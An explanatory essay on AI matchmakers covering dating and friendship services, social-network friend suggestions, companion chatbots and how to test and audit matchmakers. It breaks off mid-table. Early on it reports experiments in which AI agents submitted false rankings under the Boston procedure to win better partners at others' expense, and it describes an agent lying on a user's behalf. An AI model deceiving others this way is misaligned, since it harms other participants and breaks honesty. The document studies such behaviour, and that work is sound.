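Each simulated market had five agents who proposed and five who received proposals. The researchers gave every agent a ranking of the other side and told it everyone else's rankings. In some markets, the agents negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds, with partners either drawn at random or chosen by the proposers. In others, each proposer submitted a list, which could differ from its true ranking, and one of five procedures produced the matches. The researchers used two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran each combination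 of model, setting and rankings 100 times.

The best-known matching procedure is deferred acceptance. Every proposer applies to their first choice. Each receiver holds on to the best applicant so far and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This continues until there are no new applications. If people rank their preferences truthfully, the result is stable, meaning that no two people would both prefer each other to the matches they got.

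Deferred acceptance produced stable matches in at least 86% of runs in every setting. Negotiation with random partners never did so in more than 60%. When proposers chose whom to talk to, the rate was higher and approached 100% in a few settings, but it was usually below 70%.

The agents were also more honest than people. The table shows how often proposers submitted their true ranking. The human figures come from earlier experiments, and the lottery experiments used different instructions.

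| Procedure | AI agents | Human participants |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | about 55% |
| A variant that sacrifices some stability to give proposers better partners | 87% | about 70% |
| A lottery for the order in which proposers choose | 99–100% | 40–60% |

Proposers can't gain by lying under deferred acceptance or the lottery, and the agents seem to have understood this. Some named the procedure and its best strategy in their reasoning, though the prompts mentioned neither. They were much less honest under the "Boston" procedure, in which early acceptances are final and a false list can get a proposer a better partner. Agents that lied there often got partners they preferred, sometimes leaving others worse off. So the honesty in the table seems to depend on rules that make lying pointless, and a dating company couldn't count on it under other rules.

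Dating raises a problem that this experiment avoided. Only proposers could lie, because the receivers' rankings were fixed. In dating both sides would have agents, and no procedure can guarantee stable matches while also making honesty the best policy for everyone. Suppose two men propose to two women:

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | Elena | Ruth |
| Felix | Ruth | Elena |
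| Elena | Felix | Omar |
| Ruth | Omar | Felix |

If all four agents are honest, Omar is matched with Elena and Felix with Ruth, so both men get their first choice and both women their second. But if Elena's agent falsely claims that she would rather stay at home than meet Omar, he applies to Ruth, who prefers him and drops Felix. Felix then applies to Elena, so the lie gets her the man she wanted. A loyal agent that knew the others' preferences could work this out immediately, and a company that ran all four agents would have to forbid such lies.

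The lottery avoids this problem only by ignoring what receivers want, which may be acceptable for allocating school places but not for arranging dates. Agents were also somewhat less truthful when the same market was described as being about jobs rather than schools, so they might behave differently again when it is about love.

The agents also knew exactly whom they were supposed to prefer. A dating agent would have to guess how Elena would rank men she has never met. It could report its guess honestly and still send her to the wrong man, and the less she has talked to the men herself, the harder it is for her to correct the agent's ranking.

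## Is introducing friends a different problem?

If Elena wants an exclusive relationship, she can choose only one of the men her agent ranks. Once she has moved abroad and needs friends, she can befriend everyone she likes, and each of them can have other friends too. For a matchmaker, it also matters that finding a friend need not end the search, that friendships usually grow through repeated contact, and that people often make friends in groups.

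### How the incentives change

When two people on a dating app pair off, neither is available to anyone else. A friendship service can introduce the same good listener to one user in May and another in June, so it has less reason to ration its best candidates. But a popular person has time for only so many friendships, so showing that person to everyone would waste introductions.

In the models of romance, a perfect match was bad for business because the customer never returned. Elena might well return to a service that had found her one good friend. But if she wants a fixed number of friends, the service still earns more by finding them slowly. At $22 a month, a service that finds her a friend every three months will earn $264 by the time she has four, while one that works twice as fast will earn $132.

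Because friendships need repeated contact, companies can sell further meetups as well as introductions. Herbst (2026), in *Americans are paying $290 to meet strangers as friendship apps spread*, reports that Real Roots, which brings together groups of women, lets a group that gets along pay for more meetups in the following weeks. Real Roots therefore earns more from introductions that work, whereas few couples would pay Tinder to arrange their later dates. But the women could swap numbers and meet for free, so a company that depended on this income would have a reason to make that difficult.

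Meeting in a group also improves the odds of making a friend. If any two strangers have a 10% chance of wanting to be friends, and the chances are independent, Elena has a 41% chance of finding at least one friend among five people. Nobody has to reject anybody openly. But one unpleasant guest can spoil the evening for five people instead of one, and a company that sells seats may be tempted to admit that guest anyway to fill the table.

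### Fifty hours and a three-hour dinner

Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher at the University of Kansas, estimated in *How to make friends?* (2018) that two people need roughly 50 hours together to become casual friends, 90 to become friends and more than 200 to become close friends. Hours spent working together count for less. Hall asked 355 adults who had recently moved about someone they had met since moving, and followed 112 first-year students through their first weeks at university.

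The hours may partly result from friendship, since people spend more time with those they like. Florida Tech's *331 Time & Close Friendship* reports that students who remained acquaintances rarely spent more than 30 hours together in nine weeks. Perhaps they needed more time, or had already decided they weren't interested. Hall's figures are therefore a rough guide to how long friendships take, and don't show that any two people would become friends if a service kept them together for 50 hours.

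They are still awkward for a service that arranges a single meeting. Timeleft seats four to six strangers at a restaurant for about three hours, so Elena would need about 17 dinners with the same person to reach 50 hours. But Timeleft draws on a different mix of people each week, so after 17 dinners she could have spent 50 hours with strangers and only three with each. Timeleft's *Dinner with strangers* cites Hall's research and promises that "the hours add up faster than you would guess", which is true only if she keeps seeing the same people.

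Seating the same people together every week isn't enough either. Timothe reports in *Inside Timeleft's journey to connecting 150,000 diners monthly across 200+ cities* that the company expanded to 325 cities and then cut back to about 220. In many of the smaller cities, too few people took part, and users quickly got bored of eating with the same ten people. Elena needs another chance to see the people she liked. A service could privately ask each guest whom they would like to meet again, and seat guests together at a later dinner if they named each other.

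Two people will probably spend most of the remaining hours outside the service. If Elena swaps numbers with a woman she meets at her first dinner, they might spend the next 47 hours on walks and coffees that Timeleft never hears about. In its records, Elena could look like a customer who came once and was disappointed.

### What the services can show

Friend-meeting services have plenty of customers. Timeleft had 150,000 diners a month in August 2025. It also raised the average member's attendance from 1.4 to 2.2 events a month, partly by adding bar meetups and running groups. At that rate, even if every event lasted three hours and Elena always met the same people, she would need more than seven months to reach 50 hours with them. The increase is good for revenue, but members could be attending more events either to see new friends or because they are still looking for some.

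Timeleft says 96% of diners felt compatible with their group. This measures how pleasant the evening was, and the company's guide gives no figure for friendships. There seem to be no public figures from 2025 or 2026 on how many users of any such service made a friend they still had months later.

Alexandra Pitzer, who had just moved to Honolulu, paid Real Roots $290 to meet a group of strangers, and it sent her to a brewery with eight other women. She expects most of them to be lifelong friends. Herbst reports that other users of these services have complained that the events felt awkward and forced.

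The meetup service 222 trains its matching models on what users say after each event. This is better information than most dating apps have, because it comes from people who have met. But it could teach the models to favor people who are charming for one evening. Asking users again after three months would reveal more about whether they had become friends.

Bumble has also moved toward groups. In September 2025 it relaunched its friend-finding app, BFF, in the United States, keeping one-to-one matching and adding a groups area based on technology from Geneva, a community app it had bought. Fielding (2025), in *Bumble's new BFF app aims to spark the Great Friennassance*, quotes a survey commissioned by Bumble in which 55% of people aged 18 to 35 were looking for more local friends. The survey is evidence of demand, but it does not show whether the app meets it. Users could join groups from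 the start, but WeRSM's *Bumble BFF Relaunches With New Focus on Groups and Community Building* says the tool for discovering them would not arrive until February 2026.

Bumble also needed a new source of income. Its revenue fell 7.6% in the second quarter of 2025, according to Global Dating Insights' *Bumble bets big on friendships with revamped BFF app*. A company that sells both dating and friendship services can keep a customer who has found a partner, so BFF might slightly weaken Bumble's incentive to keep people single.

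### How social networks suggest friends

Social networks introduce people on a much larger scale. Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* explains that Facebook's system first collects candidates, such as friends of the user's friends or members of the same groups. The system then scores them and removes profiles that may break Facebook's rules.

The scores use predictions of whether the user will send a friend request and whether the other person will accept, much as in dating. The signals include the share of friends the two have in common, how recently the candidate was active, and how many requests the candidate has accepted, declined or left pending. Facebook also predicts whether a user who sends one request will go on to send more from the same row of suggestions. A suggestion can therefore rank higher because it is likely to lead to more requests, whether or not it leads to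 a better friendship.

Snapchat's friend recommender covers about 900 million users. It originally learned from a network of all friendships among recently active users. *GiGL* (2025) reports that switching to a network of people who had recently interacted improved results by 5.8% to 10.8% on the reported measures. Snapchat's measures include new friendships and new friendships in which both people communicate. The second is more informative than the click rate on friend requests, which rose 12% on the social network VK according to *GNN Applied to Ego-nets for Friend Suggestions* (2024). But it still doesn't measure closeness, since two people can exchange snaps every day and not be people who would call each other in a crisis.

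A social network has a better reason than a dating app to make its introductions last. If Elena and a new friend keep in touch through Facebook, both come back and see advertisements. But suppose Facebook can suggest one of two people to her. Kyle posts every day. He and Elena have a 60% chance of connecting, and a connection would raise their combined visits to Facebook by ten a month but have only a 1% chance of becoming a close friendship. Grace lives down the road and is rarely online. She and Elena have a 40% chance of connecting, and a connection would raise their combined visits by only two a month but have a 15% chance of becoming a close friendship.

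A system that maximises visits will suggest Kyle, who is expected to bring 6 extra visits, compared with 0.8 for Grace. But Grace is ten times as likely to become a close friend (6% against 0.6%), and the system doesn't count time spent together at her home.

These numbers are invented, but companies do measure social ties by the activity they produce. *Large Scalable Cross-Domain Graph Neural Networks for Personalized Notification at LinkedIn* (2025) reports that a new model raised the click rate on notifications about contacts, such as birthdays and new connections, by 2.62%. It lists weekly active users among its main measures of success. At Meta, *ConnectionMind* (2026) used people's social ties to recommend videos. In a test on tens of millions of users, it raised watch time by 0.43% and video sessions by 0.22%. The paper suggests that the extra sessions reflect a stronger sense of community,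 but they could also come from people watching more videos alone.

### Closed circles and people at the edge

When two people who share a friend become friends themselves, sociologists call it triadic closure, because the new tie completes a triangle. *Local network growth* (2026) explains that if most new ties form this way, triangles accumulate and the network becomes cliquish. People have always met through friends, but an algorithm that looks for candidates among friends of friends can speed this up.

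Closed circles have advantages. If Elena and Grace have a friend in common, that friend can vouch for each of them, and if all three know each other, two can share the work of helping when the third is ill. But members of a closed circle may hear little from outside, and newcomers may find it hard to join.

The method also works worst for the people who need it most. Someone with 100 friends, each of whom has 100 others, could have up to 10,000 friends of friends. If Elena knows two people in her new city, she has at most 200 friends of friends there. Facebook can also find candidates for her through shared groups, and Snapchat has tried adding data for users with few connections.

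Well-connected people are also more visible to others. Someone with 100 friends is a friend of a friend to far more people than someone with two, so the system has more chances to suggest them, and each accepted suggestion creates more chances. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that even without biased data, algorithms can interact with the shape of a network in this way, concentrating visibility and pushing groups at the edge further out.

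Morini and Pansanella (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, found a related effect in simulated social media feeds. When the feed ranked posts by popularity across the whole network, a few posts dominated, largely regardless of how well connected their creators were. When it ranked only posts from accounts each user followed, more posts were seen, but attention shifted toward creators who already had many connections. Friend suggestions may behave differently, but the simulation shows that recommending from within people's own networks can spread attention over more items while making it less equal between people.

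### What LinkedIn's suggestions did for jobs

The best evidence that such suggestions change people's lives comes from LinkedIn. Between 2015 and 2019 it ran randomised experiments on its "People You May Know" feature, involving more than 20 million users. The algorithm combined predictions of whether a user would invite someone, whether that person would accept, and how much the two would interact afterwards. LinkedIn varied these predictions and their weights, so that some users received more suggestions of close contacts and others more of distant ones.

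The 2015 experiment had over 4 million users and led to about 19 million new connections. The 2019 experiments had more than 16 million users, who made about 2 billion new connections and took 600,000 new jobs during the period.

The analysis measured the strength of a tie in two ways. The first was how often the two people exchanged messages. The second was the overlap between their contacts:

M / (D₁ + D₂ − M − 2)

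M is the number of contacts the two people share, and D₁ and D₂ are their total numbers of contacts. We subtract 2 because each person is counted among the other's contacts. If they have 100 and 112 contacts and share 10, the overlap is 10/(100 + 112 − 2 − 10) = 10/200, or 5%.

A job move counted as a "job transmission" if the user joined a company where a contact had already been working for at least a year, and the two had been connected for at least a year before the move. This doesn't prove that the contact helped. But because users were randomly assigned to versions of the algorithm, the experiments could estimate how different kinds of new tie affected such moves.

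Weak ties helped people change jobs more than strong ties did, up to a point. Job moves became more likely as the number of shared contacts rose to about ten, and less likely after that. When tie strength was measured by messages, the weakest ties helped most. Simple correlations in the same data had suggested that strong ties were more useful, so a company that relied on them alone would have recommended the wrong people for helping users change jobs.

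The experiments measured jobs, though, not friendship. Distant acquaintances are useful to job seekers partly because they hear about vacancies that close friends don't. Elena may need someone who will drive her to hospital, and the experiments don't show which suggestions would help her find that person. They do show that a company can change which kinds of ties people form, and that this can affect their lives years later.

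### When the matchmaker is also the companion

Companies that sell chatbots as friends would face a sharper conflict of interest than dating apps do if they also offered introductions. Suppose Elena pays $15 a month for an AI companion during her first year abroad. If an introduction leads her to cancel six months early, the company loses $90. A dating app would soon lose its customers if it introduced nobody, but a chatbot can provide companionship without introducing Elena to anyone.

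The conflict affects a minority of people for now. In a Pew Research survey of more than 5,000 US adults, reported by Axios, 4% used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support. 6% said chatbots helped their relationships, 7% said chatbots hurt them, and 35% said chatbots did neither.

How much an introduction would cost the company depends on whether companions replace human contact or support it. In companions' favor, *Do AI Companions Make Loneliness Worse?* (Moen, 2026), a review published by an app maker, describes experiments in which a short session with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. A companion could also help a shy user rehearse a conversation before trying it with a colleague.

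Longer trials have been less encouraging. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend three weeks either using the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. The word games were more habit-forming than Replika, which counts against the idea that all companions are addictive.

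SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes an experiment led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia with nearly 300 first-semester students. For two weeks, some texted a randomly assigned fellow student, some chatted with a very supportive AI companion, and some wrote a sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became measurably less lonely, and the companion did no better than the journal.

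The human partners were chosen at random. Being new students at the same time gave them plenty in common, so a random stranger in a city might help less. But the result suggests that a friendship service could do some good with simple matching and repeated contact, even though nobody can predict very well who will like whom.

The evidence for displacement comes mostly from studies that follow users over time. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more socially involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The study can't establish which came first, because it measured all three at the same point. People may turn to chatbots because they have few friends. Moen describes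 another 12-month study, of more than 2,000 adults, in which chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later chatbot use.

A randomised trial gives firmer evidence, though not about companions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. About 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some reported asking friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI.

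Their general wellbeing didn't change significantly. They were still less lonely than the control group two weeks after the trial, but only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. Participants also knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers. If the effect is real, an assistant that doesn't pretend to be a friend can still displace human contact by making it unnecessary to ask anyone for help.

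Companion chatbots may have opposite effects on different users, which an average would hide. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes a paper by Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, which argues that these chatbots may give well-connected people a place to practice while replacing human contact for isolated people. If so, a chatbot company would lose little revenue by introducing a well-connected user to new people, because the chatbot was never that user's main source of companionship. Introducing an isolated user would do more good but put more revenue at risk.

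## How could an AI matchmaker be tested?

A dating company usually knows that two people exchanged messages, but rarely whether they were glad they met. To find out whether introductions benefit people, researchers have to follow those people for months, including after they delete the app. Few researchers have been able to do this with a company's cooperation. Most have compared people with more and less exposure to dating apps, or couples who met online and couples who met elsewhere.

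### What Tinder changed on campus

The strongest evidence about a single app comes from how Tinder recruited its first users. In *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults*, Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong (2026) rely on Tinder's promotion through fraternities and sororities, the social clubs at American colleges. Staff pitched the app at sorority meetings, and some parties admitted only people who had downloaded it. In 2013 a Tinder representative at Tufts University estimated that 80% of club members there used the app, while 40% of all undergraduates had downloaded it.

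The researchers had survey answers from about 1.1 million students between 2008 and 2019. They measured how much club members' lives changed after Tinder's full launch in the summer of 2013, and subtracted the change among other students at the same colleges. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes whatever affected both groups equally, such as a shift in campus culture. It assumes that without the launch, the two groups would have kept changing in parallel, as they had before.

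| Outcome | Average among all students | Change among club members after Tinder |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual partners in the past year | 1.49 | +0.22 |
| In a relationship | 47% | No clear change |
| Living with a partner | 11% | No clear change |
| Sexual assault in the past year | 8.7% | +1.9 percentage points |
| Chlamydia diagnosis in the past year | 1.3% | +0.6 percentage points |
| Index of poor mental health | – | 0.03 standard deviations better |

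Relationships did not become more common or less troubled, though a company that counted dates would have considered the result a great success. The extra activity was also unequally shared. The proportion of students with at least one partner rose by about a twentieth, while the proportion with more than eight rose by about a third.

Some of the extra chlamydia diagnoses may reflect more testing, since HIV tests became more common too. The improvement in mental health was small and clearer among women. Büyükeren and colleagues suspect it came from receiving more romantic attention, because it did not shrink when they accounted for sexual activity.

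This is good evidence about what happened when Tinder arrived, but students rarely live together or marry, so we can learn little from it about lasting relationships. *Effects of Online Dating Apps on Marital and Health Outcomes* (2026), a study of counties, covers more of adult life. It estimates that between 2017 and 2023, 1% more online dating activity lowered marriage rates by 0.40% and divorce rates by 0.33%. In the earlier era of desktop dating sites, 1% more use had raised divorce rates by 0.50%. The more recent fall in divorce is not clearly good news, because there were also fewer marriages that could end in divorce.

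The county study found no increase in the average rate of sexually transmitted diseases, but it did find increases in some groups. Students could be one of those groups, which might explain the apparent conflict with the campus results.

Neither study tests a matchmaker's choices. Tinder's arrival gave students a new way to meet people, and we can't tell from its effects whether a different ranking would have served them better.

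### Couples who met online

Studies of couples measure something closer to what people want from a matchmaker, but they have produced opposite results. In a study funded by the dating company eHarmony, the psychologist John Cacioppo and colleagues surveyed 19,131 Americans who had married between 2005 and 2012. Of those who met online, 5.96% had since broken up, compared with 7.67% of those who met offline, according to Scientific American's *Meeting Your Spouse Online May Lead to A Better Marriage*. Couples who met online were also more satisfied.

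In *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love*, Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2025) found the reverse among 6,646 partnered people in 50 countries. Average satisfaction, adjusted for age, sex, social status and relationship length, was 4.20 out of 5 for people who had met their partners online and 4.28 for those who had met offline.

The paper reports this gap as an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which looks much too large. If 0.08 points were 0.43 standard deviations, one standard deviation would be only 0.19 points, so nearly everyone would have had to give almost the same answer. The paper's main statistical model implies a tiny effect of about 0.09. As Kowal and colleagues note, the Swiss study *The demography of swiping right* found no significant difference in satisfaction.

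Kowal and colleagues suggest that online dating has changed, from long profiles on websites to quick judgments on apps. That may be right, but people who look for partners online could also differ from others in personality, self-esteem or what they want, which the survey did not measure. The survey also counted people who met through social media as having met online, so some of them had never used a dating app.

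A survey of couples also leaves out those who have split up. Suppose 100 couples meet offline and 100 meet online, and in each group half are happy (5 out of 5) and half are not (3 out of 5). By the time of the survey, 40 of the unhappy offline couples have separated, but only 20 of the unhappy online couples. The remaining offline couples average 4.67 and the remaining online couples 4.25. Meeting offline now looks better for couples, although both groups began equally happy and more of the offline couples broke up.

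Kowal and colleagues recognise this danger. They reweighted their data so that the two groups were similar in age, sex, social status and relationship length, and the result stayed the same. But reweighting can't add couples who were never in the survey. To avoid the problem, researchers would have to recruit people before they meet a partner and follow all of them.

### Dating apps and mental health

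Reviews of app use and mental health mostly report harm. *The Mental Health and Well-Being Outcomes of Swiping-Based Dating App Use* combined 27 studies with 21,263 participants. App users had more trouble controlling their behaviour (a difference of 0.44 standard deviations), a worse body image (0.32) and somewhat more distress. Their general wellbeing was not significantly different. *Dating apps and their relationship with body image mental health* (2025) reviewed 45 studies and also linked apps to poorer body image and mental health, though almost all of those studies measured people only once, according to PsyPost's *Are dating apps affecting your body image?*

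A study that measures people only once can't show whether apps make people unhappy or unhappy people turn to apps. The campus study, which found a slight improvement, was designed to separate these explanations, so it deserves more weight on this question than many one-off surveys. But it covered an early version of one app, and its result may not hold for older users or today's products.

Some of the questionnaires also guarantee the result they are used to test for. Thomas, Dörfler and colleagues point out in *Problematic Online Dating* that scales for addiction to dating apps include questions about problems in the user's life, such as conflicts caused by the app. Researchers who use such a scale will find that "addicted" users have more problems, because the scale counts those problems as signs of addiction.

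Averages can also hide differences in why and when people use the apps. In *Depathologizing Queer Adults’ Dating App Use in Canada*, heavier use was associated with higher life satisfaction, but people who used the apps to win approval were more depressed and anxious. *Dating Application Use and Its Relationship with Mental Health Outcomes*, a survey of men who have sex with men in Thailand, found no difference in distress between current users, former users and men who had never used an app. Among current users, those who used the apps late at night had about twice the odds of distress. The survey doesn't show whether the late-night use or the distress came first, which is also unclear for Nora, who swipes after 11 p.m. and feels worse afterwards.

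Following the same people for longer only partly shows how a matchmaker affects them. *Burnt out and still single* (2026) found that app users became more emotionally exhausted over time and felt less able to succeed. But a long, unsuccessful search for a partner may be exhausting with or without an app. To isolate the matchmaker's effect, researchers need to compare its users with similar people who are searching without it or with a different version of it.

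### From a swipe to a better life

A company can compare two versions of its matchmaker by randomly assigning people to one or the other. It then has to decide what counts as success. Measures that are closer to what most users want take longer to observe.

| Measure | When it can be observed | How a company could raise it without helping users |
|---|---|---|
| Swipe to the right | Within seconds | Show very attractive people who will never reply |
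| Match | Within days | Show people who say yes to almost everyone |
| Conversation | Within days | Have AI write for both sides |
| Date | After a week or two | Press reluctant users to accept |
| Second date | After a few weeks | Turn away customers who are hard to please |
| Relationship | After six months or more | Count only the couples who write in |
| Wellbeing | After months or years | Survey only the users who are still active |

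Random assignment prevents some of these tricks. The analysis can count everyone under the version they were assigned to, including difficult customers the company later turned away and people who quit on the first day. Discarding people then won't make a matchmaker's results look better.

Choosing the measure in advance also prevents the company from testing many measures and announcing whichever result it likes. Suppose a new version has no effect, and the company tests it on all seven measures with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each. If the measures were independent, the chance that at least one would appear to change would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%.

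No company can wait a year to judge every small change to its ranking, so it will keep using proxies such as conversations. It could check these proxies by following users for longer in a few large experiments. If the versions that produced more conversations also produced more relationships, conversations would be a reasonable proxy for similar changes in future. Showing that people who have more conversations are more likely to find a partner wouldn't be enough, because sociable people may do both, and an algorithm that prompts more conversations won't make its users more sociable.

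### Asking people how it went

A company mostly has to ask users whether a match led to a date or anything beyond it. Hinge does this with a short survey called "We Met", which asks users whether they went on a date with a match and whether that is the type of person they would like to see again.

Survey answers can mislead because people who enjoyed their dates may be more likely to respond. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 people enjoyed their dates. If 60% of them answer the survey but only 20% of the others do, the company will receive 240 positive answers and 120 negative ones. It will conclude that two-thirds of its dates go well, when the true figure is 40%.

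Both people should get the survey, because their answers may differ. If Nora wants a second date with Victor and he regrets the first, a company that averages their answers will record half a success. It would learn more by reporting how often both people want a second date and how often at least one regrets the first.

A matchmaker that learns from these surveys also needs a separate test. If its training rewards high scores on one question, it may find people who score well on that question but are otherwise unsuitable, or learn to ask it when users are in a good mood. An independent survey that the algorithm has no access to would be harder to exploit.

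For longer-term results, psychologists already have questionnaires that researchers can compare across services.

| Scale | What it asks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | 20 questions, for example about how often people feel left out or lack companionship | 20 to 80; higher is lonelier |
| WHO-5 Well-Being Index | Five statements about the past two weeks, such as having felt cheerful | 0 to 100; higher is better |
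| Relationship Assessment Scale | Seven questions, for example about how well a partner meets one's needs | Average from 1 to 5; higher is better |

Relationship satisfaction is a poor measure of a dating service on its own, though it is the most obvious one, because only people in relationships can report it. Suppose one matchmaker finds partners for 10 of its 100 users, who rate their relationships 4.6 on average, and another finds partners for 30 of its 100, who average 4.3. The first would score higher on satisfaction despite leaving 90 people single. The loneliness and wellbeing scales avoid this problem because every user can answer them.

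Loneliness is probably the better main outcome for friendship services. The WHO-5 also includes questions about feeling rested and active, so a new baby could lower a happy couple's score. It measures how people feel, which is only part of wellbeing on some theories, so researchers should also ask users whether they got what they wanted from the service.

### Finding the people who left

To separate positive churn from disappointment, a company has to ask people who no longer have any reason to open its messages.

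The best time to ask users for permission to follow up is when they join. Researchers could then contact them by email or text after one, three, six and twelve months, whether or not they still have an account. The survey should let them say that they met someone through the app, met someone elsewhere, gave up, took a break, couldn't afford the app or no longer felt safe. If it asked only whether they were in a relationship, researchers would credit the app with partners users had met at work.

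Many people still won't reply. Suppose 500 users leave and 200 reply, of whom 80 say they met a partner on the app. That is 40% of those who replied, but the share of all 500 could be from 16%, if none of the other 300 met a partner there, to 76%, if all of them did.

Calling everyone would be expensive, but the researchers could choose 50 of the 300 silent users at random and try hard to reach them by phoning and offering payment. If 10 of the 50 had met a partner on the app, the same share of all 300 would be about 60 people. Adding these to the original 80 gives 140 out of 500, or 28%. This estimate has a margin of error, but it is much better than assuming that silent users resemble those who replied.

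They should also contact people more than once. A user who leaves with a partner in March may be single again and back on the app in August. A company that checked only who had an account in September would mistake this person for someone who had never left.

### When one user's treatment changes another's result

The usual way to test a website is to randomly assign each user to the old or new version. On a dating app, this can give badly wrong answers because users share the same pool of people, so the version one user gets can change another user's outcome. Statisticians call this problem interference.

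Suppose 200 men and 100 women use an app, and each woman has time for one first date a week. The men therefore get 100 dates between them, or 0.5 each. The company gives half the men a new algorithm that puts them higher on women's lists. These men now get 60 dates a week and the others get 40.

In the experiment, men with the new algorithm average 0.6 dates and men without it average 0.4, an apparent improvement of 50%. But the algorithm only moves dates from one group of men to the other. When the company gives it to every man, the women still have time for only 100 dates, so the men average 0.5 again.

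Interference can also hide a benefit. If a company tests a feature that stops half the men from sending rude messages, women may become more willing to answer everybody. The other men would then get more replies too, so comparing the two groups would miss much of the improvement.

Büyükeren and colleagues faced this problem because club members and other students date each other. They repeated their analysis, gradually dropping the comparison students most likely to be affected, until the only ones left were on campuses where about 2% of students belonged to clubs. The results barely changed. They then compared whole colleges, which revealed effects on students outside the clubs that a comparison within colleges could not have shown. Where clubs were common, these students also had more partners and, unlike club members, became more likely to live with a partner.

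A company can reduce interference by randomising cities, so that everyone in Denver gets the new matchmaker and everyone in Portland keeps the old one. Most people date near home, so few introductions will pair people from different cities. When CoupLink tested its ranking by region, only 0.003% of users switched areas during the study.

CoupLink compared only two areas, so a festival or snowstorm in one of them could have distorted the result. Sekiya and colleagues analysed 56 daily figures, but one such event can affect many days, so they treat their significance tests as suggestive. In a test across dozens of cities, such events would tend to even out.

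Some companies get more comparisons from a few cities by switching each city back and forth between versions every week. This can work for measuring likes, which people give immediately, but not relationships, because a couple who meet under one version may decide to move in together under the other.

### How many people, and how many cities?

Suppose 20% of users are in a relationship six months after joining, and a company wants to know whether a new matchmaker raises this to 23%. If users didn't affect one another, the number needed in each group would be:

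n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.23 × 0.77] / (0.23 − 0.20)² ≈ 2,940

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The expression in square brackets measures how much outcomes vary by chance.

Randomising by city requires more people than randomising by user, because users in the same city tend to have similar outcomes. A city with many young single people will have more new couples under either version. The intra-cluster correlation measures this similarity. If it is 0.01, about 1% of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between cities.

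Even a correlation this small greatly increases the sample needed. If researchers follow 500 people in each city, they have to multiply the sample by 1 + (500 − 1) × 0.01, or 5.99. Each group then needs about 17,600 people, from 36 cities. If only half of those invited answer the final survey, the company has to invite over 35,000 people per group.

The experiment would need about 30 cities per group even if it followed an unlimited number of people in each, because the differences between cities would remain. Researchers can reduce the effect of those differences by pairing similar cities and randomly assigning one from each pair to each group, or by adjusting for how many users found partners in each city the previous year.

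Companies have an understandable reason to test lower steps of the ladder, since more common outcomes can be tested with fewer people. Without the adjustment for cities, detecting a 15% relative improvement takes about 690 people per group if half of them would normally achieve the outcome, which might be true of having a conversation. If only 2% would normally achieve it, the test needs about 36,700 people per group.

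Effects on wellbeing are even harder to detect. Suppose the new matchmaker leads an additional 3% of its users into relationships, and each of those people gains 10 points on the WHO-5. Average wellbeing among all users would rise by only 0.3 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the company would need about 70,000 people per group to detect this, even without interference. A wellbeing survey is therefore better at catching large harms than at confirming modest benefits, and a result of "no significant change" may mean only that the study was too small.

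Tinder has enough users for an experiment like this. A start-up in one city does not, but it could use its waiting list. It would start matching a randomly chosen half of its applicants now and the other half six months later, and compare how lonely the two groups were just before the second group started. Interference should be small if the service is a tiny part of the city's dating scene. Waiting applicants can still use other apps, so the company would learn whether its service adds anything to what people would do without it. That is arguably more useful to customers than knowing whether its latest version beats the previous one.

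### Looking for divided loyalty from outside

Experiments on relationships need the company's cooperation. Without it, outsiders can still investigate the narrower question of whether the matchmaker treats people differently when the company's revenue is at stake.

One method uses pairs of test accounts that are alike except for one thing. Both profiles might describe women of the same age in the same city, and both accounts might log in at the same times and like the same kinds of profile. After two weeks, one account turns off automatic renewal or visits the cancellation page. The auditors then compare the people each account is shown, the number of likes it receives, the text of its notifications and the prices it is offered. They need many pairs, because even two identical accounts will never see exactly the same people. They should choose at random which account in each pair shows signs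 of leaving.

If someone gets a burst of likes after visiting the cancellation page, the company may have been holding likes back, or an algorithm that optimises retention may have started showing the account to more people. The auditors could distinguish these explanations by controlling both the account that sends a like and the one that receives it. For example, one test account could like another at noon on Monday, and the auditors would record when the like appears on the second account.

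Suppose they do this with 40 pairs of recipients, and in 30 pairs the like first reaches the account that seems about to leave. If the app ignored signs of leaving, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance in only about two of every thousand audits, so this result would be strong evidence that the app times its likes to keep people from leaving.

Auditors can test the effect of payment in the same way, but apps openly sell extra visibility, so paying accounts should do better in some ways. The auditors would have to look for differences that the company doesn't advertise, such as worse suggestions for people who have stopped paying or who have just paid for a year.

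Fake accounts have serious drawbacks. They usually break the app's rules, and the company may detect and delete them, or treat them unusually well if it suspects an audit. They can also waste the time of real people, who may like a profile and wait for an answer. Auditors can limit this by setting narrow filters and never replying, but the algorithm may soon rate an account that never replies as unattractive. For many questions, volunteers who already use the app are a better choice because they behave like real users. Researchers could recruit these volunteers, buy a subscription for a randomly chosen half, and ask all of them to share the data that the app holds on them.

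### When the best advice is to stop paying

Auditors can test a conversational matchmaker by presenting it with situations in which honest advice would cost the company money and seeing what it recommends.

| The user's situation | Good advice | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
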